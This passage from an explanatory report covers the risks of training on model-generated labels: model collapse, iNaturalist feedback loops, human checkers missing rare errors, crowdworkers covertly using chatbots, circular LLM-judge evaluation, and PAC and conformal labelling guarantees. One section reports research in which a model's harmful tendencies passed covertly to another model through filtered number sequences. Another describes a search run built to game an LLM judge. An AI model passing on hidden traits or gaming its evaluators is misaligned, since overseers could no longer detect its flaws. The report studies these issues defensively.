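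The wildlife recursion suggests that keeping the human labels helps but may not fully solve the problem. Suppose the group starts with 500 human labels and adds 500 model labels each round. After ten retrainings the error is 9.0%, compared with 15.3% if each new set of model labels replaces everything before it. But the error keeps rising slowly, because the 0.02 adds new mistakes every round. The new errors in the regression proof are random and tend to cancel out, whereas mistaking a marten for a polecat because they look alike is a systematic error that doesn't cancel out when repeated.

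Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) later showed theoretically in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in the setting they analysed, mixing in even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stay within a fixed limit without falling.

A labelling pipeline has some protection that a text generator lacks, because its photos are real. A photo of a marten stays in the collection even when its label is wrong, so someone can look at it again. A group loses that protection if it discards photos that the model labelled with low confidence.

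### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's outputs can also pass on traits that nobody would find by reading them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

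More worrying traits spread in the same way. When the teacher model had learned to give harmful answers, students trained on numbers it generated also gave some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or from very closely related ones. It generally failed when they came from different model families. It also requires training, since showing the student the same numbers in a prompt did not pass on the preference. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of the effect for a simplified case. If a teacher is one small training step away from a shared starting point, a small step towards imitating its outputs moves the student towards the teacher in general, whatever the inputs are. Two copies of a model have the same internal layout, so a change that reproduces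 the teacher's numbers also tends to reproduce whatever else changed in the teacher.

This effect is not limited to language models. In one experiment, a small image classifier was trained to copy a teacher's outputs on random noise. It then recognised over half of a set of handwritten digits, even though those outputs had nothing to do with digits.

The effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it mostly to a few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those points out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

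None of these experiments tested an ordinary labelling project. A species name carries far less information than a long string of numbers, and the wildlife group's image classifier was probably not trained from the same starting model as the language model that labels its photos. The risk is more realistic when a company uses one version of a language model to label or write training data for the next. Checking that every label is correct would not rule it out, but using a labeller from a different model family would probably prevent it.

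### iNaturalist

The platform iNaturalist runs something close to the full loop in public. A person uploads a photo of a moth, the software suggests species, and the person picks one. If another user agrees, the record can become "research grade", which means that enough of its identifiers agree. The photo and its label can then help train the next model.

An iNaturalist record doesn't have to be research grade to be used for training. Users in the forum thread *North American Sinea ID and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem* quote a help page that says this, though it also says that records with community agreement get priority. The users disagree about whether a record identified only by its uploader can be included. According to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), the January model covered 112,613 taxa (species and broader groups).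 A taxon is added once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations, and iNaturalist releases a new model every month or two.

iNaturalist has measured the accuracy of its records several times. For *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, staff drew 1,000 records at random in January 2024 and asked experienced users to check them. Of the 534 that were research grade, 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. iNaturalist had about 108 million research-grade records at the time, so a 2% error rate would mean roughly two million mistakes.

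In a second experiment, iNaturalist estimated accuracy at 97% for research-grade records and 79% for records still awaiting agreement. In the third, which used 10,000 records, iNaturalist (2024) again found 95% accuracy for research-grade records overall, but 81% for common European fungi, with a margin of error from 68% to 91%. The averages depend heavily on mallards, monarch butterflies and other species that are easy to identify. The first two experiments together included five research-grade records of rare African insects, of which three were correct.

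These are useful estimates of label quality, but they don't measure feedback, because the published results don't separate records that began with a model suggestion from those that didn't. The checkers could also see the earlier identifications, so the records are not an audit sample. Staff argued that any errors by the checkers could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But existing answers strongly influence people in other labelling tasks, so any errors seem more likely to have raised it.

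iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* compares two models that staff trained on the same taxa but with different selections of photos. Staff tested both on 1,000 research-grade records from each major group. The results differed by less than about two percentage points, so staff should be suspicious of any smaller apparent improvement. But both models learned from the same pool of records, and staff checked their answers against the species users had agreed on. If the pool contained a mistake that earlier models had spread, both models could repeat it and be marked correct.

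The same difficulty affects research on particular species. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (Bürger and Chory, 2024) covers 105,218 research-grade records of paintbrushes, a group of about 200 similar-looking wildflowers. The first identification matched the final one in 53.3% of cases when the user had picked a model suggestion, and in 48.5% when they had not. Records with a suggestion also reached research grade sooner, after a median of 3.5 days, compared with nearly eight for those without.

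The suggestions may have been better than people's own first guesses, or later users may have been more willing to agree with them. Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final labels, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. They do show that users correct many mistakes, because 29.5% of the records had the wrong paintbrush species at some point before reaching research grade. Rare species may benefit less. For *Castilleja puberula*, a plant of conservation concern in Colorado, the model often suggests two relatives that are more common, and many records of the plant never reach research grade.

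Other researchers disagree about how much the model's suggestions influence later identifiers. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that users confirm the model's mistakes, typically North American or European species suggested for animals in Brazil, but gives no count. *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, which compares iNaturalist with museum plant collections, cites work suggesting that the model has less effect after the first identification than people assume.

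The forum thread is named after *Sinea*, a genus of spiny assassin bugs. Its first poster believes that early users called every spiny specimen *Sinea spinipes*, that the model learned to do the same, and that new users now repeat the mistake. Telling the species apart requires a close look at tiny spines that are probably invisible in the small images the model uses. The poster knows the insects and the account is plausible, but nobody in the thread tested it. Another user there points out that people often choose a wrong species when the list also offers a correct one, so the model isn't responsible for every error that follows a suggestion.

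Users also report mixed results from trying to break such loops. In *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works*, one user says they spent years correcting moth pupae misidentified as *Dargida procinctus* with no change in the model. In *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species*, another says that suggestions for a Californian oak slowly improved after they added photos and identified thousands of records.

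The second thread also contains an argument that a model may learn an error from correct labels. Adults of two tussock moth species look the same in photos, but their caterpillars don't. Only one of the species lives in the far north, so users there can correctly name its adults from the location. The model therefore trains on many correctly labelled adults of that species and few of the other, and gives that species' name to adults everywhere. If this is right, relabelling would not fix the error, and the model would have to name only the genus wherever both species live.

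iNaturalist could test for feedback directly, because it marks identifications that users picked from the model's list. Staff could train one model on all eligible records and another without those that rest only on such picks, with equal numbers of photos per species. They could then compare the two on photos that experts had labelled without seeing any earlier answer. If the first model made more of the old model's particular mistakes, feedback would be the likely reason. The test would not be perfectly clean, since users in *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users* say that they often pick a species from the list just to save typing a name they already know.

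## Effects on annotators' attention, skill and motivation

iNaturalist users who pick a species from the list just to save typing work differently because of the software. Routing goes further, because it changes which photos people see. Once the wildlife group's model takes the easy ones, volunteers either label a run of dark, blurred and half-hidden animals or check model labels that are nearly all correct.

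### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as wrong labels are for someone checking labels. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a mock baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but they remained about as good at telling targets from everything else. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies reported the largest increases in the evidence required, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average increase may be smaller.

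Training volunteers more in telling martens from polecats would therefore not solve the problem, and a better model would solve only part of it. Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 photos and a volunteer checking them misses 20% of the errors, so 20 remain. A better model mislabels 30, but the volunteer now misses 40% of them, so 12 remain. The finished labels then contain 40% fewer errors, although the model makes 70% fewer.

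Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect in labelling itself. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, knowing roughly how many of each to expect. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person catches a cancerous cell with probability p, a majority of three independent voters catches it with probability

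p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. Extra votes then make the labels worse.

The bias reversed when 90% of the cells were cancerous, and students labelled more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous. Routing could cause both problems in the wildlife project. Volunteers who check labels that are mostly correct will let errors through. Volunteers whose queue is full of possible martens may start to mistake polecats for martens.

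Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 annotators on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The annotators also saw cells with known answers and learned after each one whether they had been right. When 20% of those known cells were cancerous too, the combined yes-or-no votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Models trained on these votes missed 24%, so most of the bias passed into them. Raising the cancerous share of the known cells to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms, in both the labels and the models.

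Another remedy leaves the mix of images alone. Some annotators gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no, and the researchers corrected the probabilities with the formula

ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. They fitted α and β on the cells with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately made misses more common. But when the researchers also corrected the average of nine people's answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The averages had been too low. Of the cells with an average between 0.29 and 0.43, about three-quarters were cancerous, and the correction moved many of them above 0.5.

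### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to plant fake threats in baggage scans. Software projects a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they spot it. The wildlife group could similarly label known martens "polecat", mix them in with the labels that volunteers check, and reveal the answer after each one.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of the Ts in the 250 ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback. The extra displays helped about equally whether the researchers scattered them or put them in one block.

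The benefit was narrow. Students who had to look for both T and O found more Ts but no more Os when the planted displays contained only Ts. In an eye-tracking version, the researchers planted both letters but one more often, and detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked at no more items than before, but they looked earlier at those resembling the letter planted more often. Planting martens labelled "polecat" would therefore probably not help volunteers notice a raccoon dog labelled "badger".

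Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common, rather than to feedback alone. This would explain why their result appears to contradict the meta-analysis, in which feedback after every answer made the prevalence effect larger. Feedback on ordinary items mostly confirms that there is nothing to find, whereas feedback on planted items makes targets seem common.

Planting a few errors adds little work. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, adding 89 planted errors raises the error rate that volunteers see from 2% to 10%. At 20 seconds each, the planted errors take an extra half an hour. Raising the rate to 50% would take 960 planted errors and nearly double the work.

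Planted errors may also make people object to correct labels. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their target was a T, which is unmistakable once someone looks at it, unlike a wet polecat. A second checker may work equally well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, although reading everything twice takes far more work than checking 89 extra photos.

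Planted errors can also be used to measure how well people check AI outputs. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed planting them regularly to detect over-reliance. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that judges teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. The rarity of errors can't fully explain why they missed so many, because about a quarter of the outputs they rated were wrong. Experts also often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

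People may not notice when a model stops working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart recordings with an AI whose accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

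Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which should reduce anchoring. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but in the last stage their final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their self-confidence had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. A project that uses this design should therefore keep the first answers instead of overwriting them.

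### Losing skill and gaining it

People may also lose an ability they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop.

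This finding is less certain to apply to labelling than the prevalence effect is. The prevalence effect appears with letters, luggage and cell images, among professionals and students, and Epping and colleagues found it on a working labelling platform. A colonoscopist steers a camera while searching a moving image, and an AI that marks suspicious spots could change where they look, whereas a wildlife volunteer studies a still photo for as long as they like.

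The risk also depends on the model's role. Volunteers who only approve its suggestions get little practice in naming animals, while those who label difficult photos unaided still get plenty. DeepMind's fact-checkers seem to have improved on that kind of item. Beginners are worse off when only difficult photos go to people, because they need to see clear photos of martens to learn to recognise a blurred one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The wildlife group could do this by giving volunteers a weekly batch of ordinary photos with no suggestions, which would also show whether anyone's unaided accuracy was falling.

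People can pick up a model's habits as well as lose their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people pick up less of an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts, so they may have started with weaker views of their own.

A model can also help people improve. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Project Sidewalk, whose users explore street images and mark obstacles for people with mobility disabilities. The model uses a person's behaviour and rules about streets to predict whether the label they are placing is a mistake, and if so the software intervenes. The model doesn't suggest labels itself. The researchers wrote simple rules to produce rough training labels, and then needed as few as 50 expert-checked labels to fine-tune the model.

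In a trial with 34 newcomers, those who got prompts placed labels with 19.2% higher precision and worked just as fast. Precision doesn't measure how many obstacles people missed. Understanding of accessibility and confidence in spotting problems rose in both groups, which suggests that people learned from the task itself. The higher precision could come entirely from the prompts rather than from greater skill. If the wildlife group tried similar prompts, it could switch them off after a month to see whether any improvement lasted.

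### What keeps volunteers interested

A workshop report by Fortson, Shanley and colleagues (2026), *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research*, warns that tools meant to raise productivity and retain volunteers may reduce volunteers' opportunities to learn. It cites one earlier study for this and calls for more research. It also warns that automated interactions may put volunteers off. Projects could lose a lot of work as a result, since people gave Zooniverse 1.6 million hours in 2023 and many volunteers take part partly to learn.

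It is less clear whether volunteers miss the easy photos. Skorupska, Stryjek and colleagues (2024), in *Citizen Science and Machine Learning for Research and Nature Conservation*, argue that deciding whether a photo contains an animal is unattractive work that "even a kid could do". Their research with older adults suggested that people prefer a challenge, such as recognising an individual lynx by its coat. If so, volunteers benefit when a model removes the empty photos.

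But Bowyer and colleagues reported in *This Image Intentionally Left Blank* (2015) that blank images increased participation in Snapshot Serengeti, a Zooniverse project with photos from motion-triggered cameras. Blank frames are quick to label and may make the next animal more exciting. The preferences people state may also poorly predict how long they keep labelling. The wildlife group could leave a few empty frames and clear photos of badgers in some volunteers' queues, then compare those volunteers with the rest on how many photos they label and how many of them return the following week.

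Paid annotators have a different reason to dislike routing. If a hard photo takes a minute instead of 20 seconds and the rate per photo stays the same, their hourly pay falls by two-thirds. That gives them a motive to rush or to ask a chatbot for the answer.

### Annotators who use chatbots without saying so

When a paid worker copies a chatbot's answer, the group pays the human rate for a model's label. On the blurred photos of martens in the routing example, people were 20 points more accurate than the model. If 40% of workers gave these photos to a chatbot no better than the group's own model, the gain from using people would fall to 12 points, below the 15 needed to justify the cost.

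*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise texts. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran their own survey about drones. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. These criteria caught 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Both figures are approximate because nobody knew for certain who had used a chatbot, but the gap is large enough to show that the choice of platform matters.

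Countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific users asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, but only four of the 50 who took the ordinary survey appeared to, so the request may have made no difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, though it was still at least 27.5%, measured with a different detection method. But 29.4% of the answers were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

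Researchers often look for the wrong signs that a crowdworker has used a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers written by language models, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. Six of the 44 researchers had kept suspected answers without treating them differently.

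Chatbot use is harder to detect in labels than in written answers. A worker who asks a chatbot about a photo and then clicks "polecat" pastes no text and leaves no writing style to examine. The labelling software can record that the worker switched tabs, but Xu and Malkin found that this alone produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. A better check might be to include photos that people usually label correctly but popular chatbots get wrong in the same way. A worker who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answer is probably using one.

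The 2025 estimates were also made before agents that can operate a browser and complete a whole task themselves became widely available. When Xu and Malkin tried agents from several companies on their survey, the agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined to answer questions meant for people. Instructions addressed to AI may therefore stop some agents, but not a worker who photographs the screen and asks a chatbot to identify the animal.

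## Checking label quality with independent human samples

If the wildlife group unknowingly pays for chatbot answers and uses them as reference labels, it ends up scoring one model against another. Reviewed suggestions can cause the same problem. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 photos, and reviewers keep all its right suggestions and half of the wrong ones. They change ten labels, so the model's answers match the other 90 and its measured accuracy is 90%. If the true accuracy is a and reviewers keep a share k of the wrong suggestions, the measured accuracy is

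a + k(1 − a).

An evaluation is circular when the model under test helped produce the reference labels. A circular evaluation can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a rival model is right on 85 of the 100 photos, there are only two possible species, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Ten of the reviewed labels are the first model's uncorrected errors. The rival matches 85% of the 90 correct labels and 15% of the ten wrong ones, so it scores 78% and the group would keep the worse model. Circularity may also explain part of the rise in GPT-4's F1 score in the New York study, because the people who provided the reference labels had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

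### Language models as judges of search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this problem since 2023. To compare two search systems, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, and people have traditionally made those judgements. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that if the same model both ranks the documents and judges their relevance, its ranking will get a score that is too high and possibly perfect.

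A test came in 2024 at TREC, an annual evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each a set of ranked passages for 301 queries from Bing's search logs. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared NIST's usual human judgements with those of UMBRELA, an open-source version of a method that Microsoft uses at Bing. UMBRELA has GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to it). The researchers scored every run with the human grades and again with UMBRELA's, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

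τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

On the 27 queries that people had judged without help, τ was 0.89, so the rankings put about one pair of runs in 18 in a different order. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges for ranking whole systems. They also saw no obvious benefit from having people edit its grades, because the resulting ranking was no closer to the fully human one.

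Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. They found a τ of only 0.51 among the 20 best runs, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were ranked in the opposite order. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because good runs have similar scores, and with 27 queries, two human judges might also have disagreed about many of those pairs. NIST had no second set of human judgements to test this.

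Their evidence on circularity is more convincing. One team deliberately submitted a run that used GPT-4o as a judge. The team pooled the top results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and put the passages GPT-4o preferred at the top. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA, by re-sorting each run according to UMBRELA's grades. The runs improved by human judgement, so the tool is useful for search. But its grades were no longer a reliable way to identify the best runs. Twelve runs now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, meaning that the two sets of grades ranked most pairs of runs in opposite orders. The simulation is an extreme case because the same grades both sorted and scored the runs. However,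 UMBRELA is public, so any team could have used it to get close to this result.

Circularity can also arise by accident when a system and its judge share a language model or a similar prompt, as *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one family of models for judging, or taking a majority vote of several models, excluding any related to the system under test. Either method removes the most obvious overlap, but models from different companies also share many errors, so the researchers still recommend human judgements as an independent check.

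Those judgements are less independent if people see the model's grades first. In the 2024 data, the average τ for individual queries was 0.55 when assessors worked without UMBRELA's grades and 0.72 when they edited them, though some of the gap may be due to the two groups of queries being different. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people checked whether a cited passage supported a sentence. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they started from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. Some of the extra agreement may come from fewer human mistakes, because when people and GPT-4o disagreed, an independent person sided with GPT-4o more often.

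TREC still used human judges in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that grades from a group of newer models again ranked whole runs much as people did, but agreed with people less on individual queries. In a separate task, teams submitted automatic grades on a five-point scale, and the best matched the human grade only 30% to 34% of the time. Models can rank runs much as people do despite many wrong grades because the errors partly cancel out when researchers average over many passages and queries. Similarly, a wildlife model might give a good total count of deer but name the wrong species in many photos.

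A model influenced even these human grades. Assessors counted how many subtopics a passage covered, using a list that GPT-4.1 had drafted and people had reviewed. If the list left out part of what a searcher wanted, both the assessors and the models would have missed it.

### Drawing an audit sample

The wildlife group can avoid circularity by auditing a random sample of the finished collection, including photos that the model labelled with high confidence and no person has seen. The group should hide the model's label from auditors and not give them a shortlist of species. It also shouldn't tell them why they received a photo, because someone who expects errors may judge differently.

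A random sample matters because the model may be confident in whole groups of wrong labels. It might even make more mistakes when its labels are for one purpose than for another, without becoming less confident.

With only a few hundred photos to audit, the group can use its best annotators. Two specialists could label each photo separately and then resolve their disagreements, and the number of disagreements would give a rough idea of how reliable their labels are. The group should keep these photos out of the training set. It should also draw new ones from time to time, because if it picks the best of 20 models using the same 500 photos, part of that model's score will be luck.

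The sample size depends on the precision the group needs. If auditors find errors in 4% of 500 photos, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. Small samples, like Yi's check of 60 fields in the French directories, show very little about the overall error rate, even when they contain no errors.

A simple random sample also contains few photos of rare species. If the model labels 300 of the 10,000 photos "polecat", only about 15 of them will be among the 500. The group could instead draw 150 photos from those 300 and 350 from the other 9,700. Each error in the first sample then represents two errors in the collection, and each error in the second represents about 28. If auditors find 60 errors in the first sample and seven in the second, the estimated total is 120 + 194 = 314, or 3.1% of the collection. The group also learns that about 40% of its polecat labels are wrong, which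 it could not tell from the overall rate.

### PAC labelling

An audit measures the error rate, but the group may also want to keep it below a limit. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, present a way to do this by choosing how many model labels to accept. For n items, an error limit ε and a permitted risk α, PAC labelling aims for

P(wrong labels ÷ n ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

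With a 5% limit and 95% assurance, ε and α are both 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model labels all 10,000 photos and gives each an uncertainty score, such as 1 minus its confidence.
2. The group draws a random sample of m photos, and a specialist labels them.
3. For each possible threshold, the group counts the sampled photos that the model labelled wrongly with an uncertainty at or below it. From this count it calculates an upper bound on the share of such errors in the whole collection.
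4. The group finds the lowest threshold at which the upper bound exceeds 5%. It keeps the model's labels below that threshold and has the specialist label everything else.

If e is the number of errors at or below the threshold divided by m, a simple upper bound is

e + z × √(e(1 − e) ÷ m),

where z is 1.645 for 95% assurance. Suppose the specialist has labelled 500 photos. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.10, the model made 12 errors, so e is 2.4% and the upper bound is 3.5%. That threshold passes. At 0.20 it made 20 errors, so e is 4% and the upper bound is 5.4%. That threshold fails even though the observed rate is below the limit, because a collection with slightly more than 5% errors could easily produce such a sample. With 2,000 audited photos, the same 4% rate would give an upper bound of 4.7% and pass.

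The proof shows why the group can check hundreds of thresholds without the risk of passing one by luck adding up. As the threshold rises, the group accepts more model labels, so the number of wrong ones can't fall. There is therefore a first threshold, u*, at which the true share of errors exceeds 5%. The final labels can break the limit only if the procedure goes beyond u*, which requires the upper bound at u* to be 5% or less. A valid 95% upper bound falls below the true value at most 5% of the time, so the risk for the whole procedure is also at most 5%.

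The simple formula is only approximate. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, even though an error-free sample of 500 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. For labels that are either right or wrong, Candès and colleagues used a stricter bound that also holds for small samples. They used the simple formula for numerical data, such as predicted protein structures. In one setting, the error was 0.367, slightly above the limit of 0.36.

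The next table gives their results with a 5% limit. GPT-4o labelled the items in the three text tasks and gave its own confidence in the labels, and an older image classifier labelled the ImageNet photos. The last two columns show the results when experts labelled every item whose uncertainty was 0.1 or more.

| Task | Error with model labels only | Expert labels saved by PAC labelling | Expert labels saved by the fixed threshold | Error with the fixed threshold |
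|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet photos | 21.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

PAC labelling kept the error below 5% on all four tasks in at least 95% of 1,000 repetitions. The fixed threshold did slightly better on two tasks but exceeded the 5% limit on the other two, and a group without expert labels couldn't have known on which tasks it would do so.

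A more accurate model did not always save more work. The model made the fewest errors on misinformation, but PAC labelling saved more than three times as many expert labels on ImageNet, probably because the classifier's confidence scores better separated right labels from wrong ones. Improving GPT-4o's confidence scores with information about each article's source raised the saving on political bias from 13.7% to 16.7%. A router trained to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised it to 41.6%. These models are old, and current ones would probably save more.

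### What the guarantee covers

The 95% refers to the randomness of the sampling. If 100 groups audited the same collection with different random samples, no more than about five should end up with over 5% wrong labels, but no group could tell from its own sample whether it was one of the five.

The 5% limit applies to the whole collection. PAC labelling treats the specialist's labels as correct, so all the permitted errors can be in the model's labels. If the model labels half the photos, up to 10% of its labels can be wrong, and if it labels a fifth, up to 25%. Anyone who later uses only the model-labelled photos may get much worse data than the 5% limit suggests. The limit also doesn't guarantee accurate labels for rare species. In a collection of 10,000 photos it allows 500 errors, so all 200 martens could be mislabelled without exceeding the limit.

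The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence scores are, but poor scores save little work. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of photos at every level of confidence. With an audit of 500 photos, a threshold passes only if no more than 18 of the audited labels it would accept are wrong, so the group can accept only about 18% of the model's labels. If the errors were instead concentrated in the least confident fifth of the photos, the model could label most of the rest.

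The assumption that the specialist is always right matters more. Any mistakes in the photos the specialist labels add to the 5%. Mistakes in the audit can also cause a bad threshold to pass. If the specialist sees the model's labels and overlooks half of the 20 errors in the example, the recorded rate falls to 2% and the upper bound to 3.0%. The threshold of 0.20 then passes, and the group has a formal guarantee for labels that should have failed.

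### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

A group that plans to publish the model's labels separately needs a limit on those labels alone. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, provide one with a method called Conformal Labeling. It controls the expected value of

wrong model labels accepted ÷ model labels accepted.

The method compares the model's confidence in each new label with its confidence in its known mistakes. Suppose a specialist labels 500 random photos and finds that the model got 50 wrong. For each of the other 9,500 photos, the software calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of those 50 mistakes about which the model was more confident than it is about the new label. A p-value of 0.02 means that the model is more confident about this label than it was about nearly all its known mistakes.

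The software then calculates how many labels to accept. From the sample, it estimates that about 970 of the remaining labels are wrong, after a small correction built into the formula. About a fifth of those, or 193, should have p-values at or below a cut-off of 0.2. If at least 3,868 labels in total are at or below that cut-off, the group can accept them all and expect no more than 5% to be wrong. The software uses the highest cut-off that passes this test.

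In one experiment on difficult mathematics problems with a 5% error target, 4.72% of the answers Conformal Labeling accepted were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method. In a second experiment, Conformal Labeling accepted 95.27% of the model's correct answers, while the strongest alternative accepted 43.08%.

Conformal Labeling limits the average error rate over many possible samples, so a single run can exceed 5%, whereas PAC labelling limits the probability of exceeding it. Even if the average error rate across all species is low, many polecat labels could be wrong. The group could run Conformal Labeling separately on the photos that the model labels "polecat", but it would need enough audited photos with that label.

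*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the PAC approach to three kinds of labeller. Photos with the lowest uncertainty would go to a fast model, those in the middle to a slower model that reasons before answering, and the rest to people. The software tries many pairs of uncertainty thresholds, calculates an upper bound on the error for each, and chooses the cheapest pair whose bound is within the allowed error. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this cost 78.51% less than using people for everything and kept the error below 5%.

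HyPAC limits the overall error, so the error among the model labels can again be higher. It also assumes that people are more accurate than the reasoning model, and that the reasoning model is more accurate than the fast one. DeepMind's crowdworkers would not have met the condition for people, because they were less accurate than the AI on the whole set of sentences. Zeng and colleagues found that uncertainty calculated from the model's internal probabilities was more reliable than the confidence it stated in words, as in the earlier tests of ChatGPT.

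### Data that change over time

PAC labelling, Conformal Labeling and HyPAC all assume that the audited items represent the ones the group hasn't checked. That is true of a random sample from a finished collection, but the wildlife group receives new photos every month. In winter there may be snow, different animals and longer nights, so a threshold the group set in June may let through too many errors in January.

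Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, deal with this by auditing every batch. Their method, CARED, labels cells in microscope images of tissue, where the mix and appearance of cells change as a pathologist moves across a slide. For each cell, the software lists every type that scores above that type's current cut-off. If the list has one type, the cell gets that label and skips review. If it has several, a pathologist can choose from the list later. Experts also label a random tenth of each batch, and the software uses their labels to adjust a number called the level for each cell type:

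new level = old level + step size × Σ (target error − miss).

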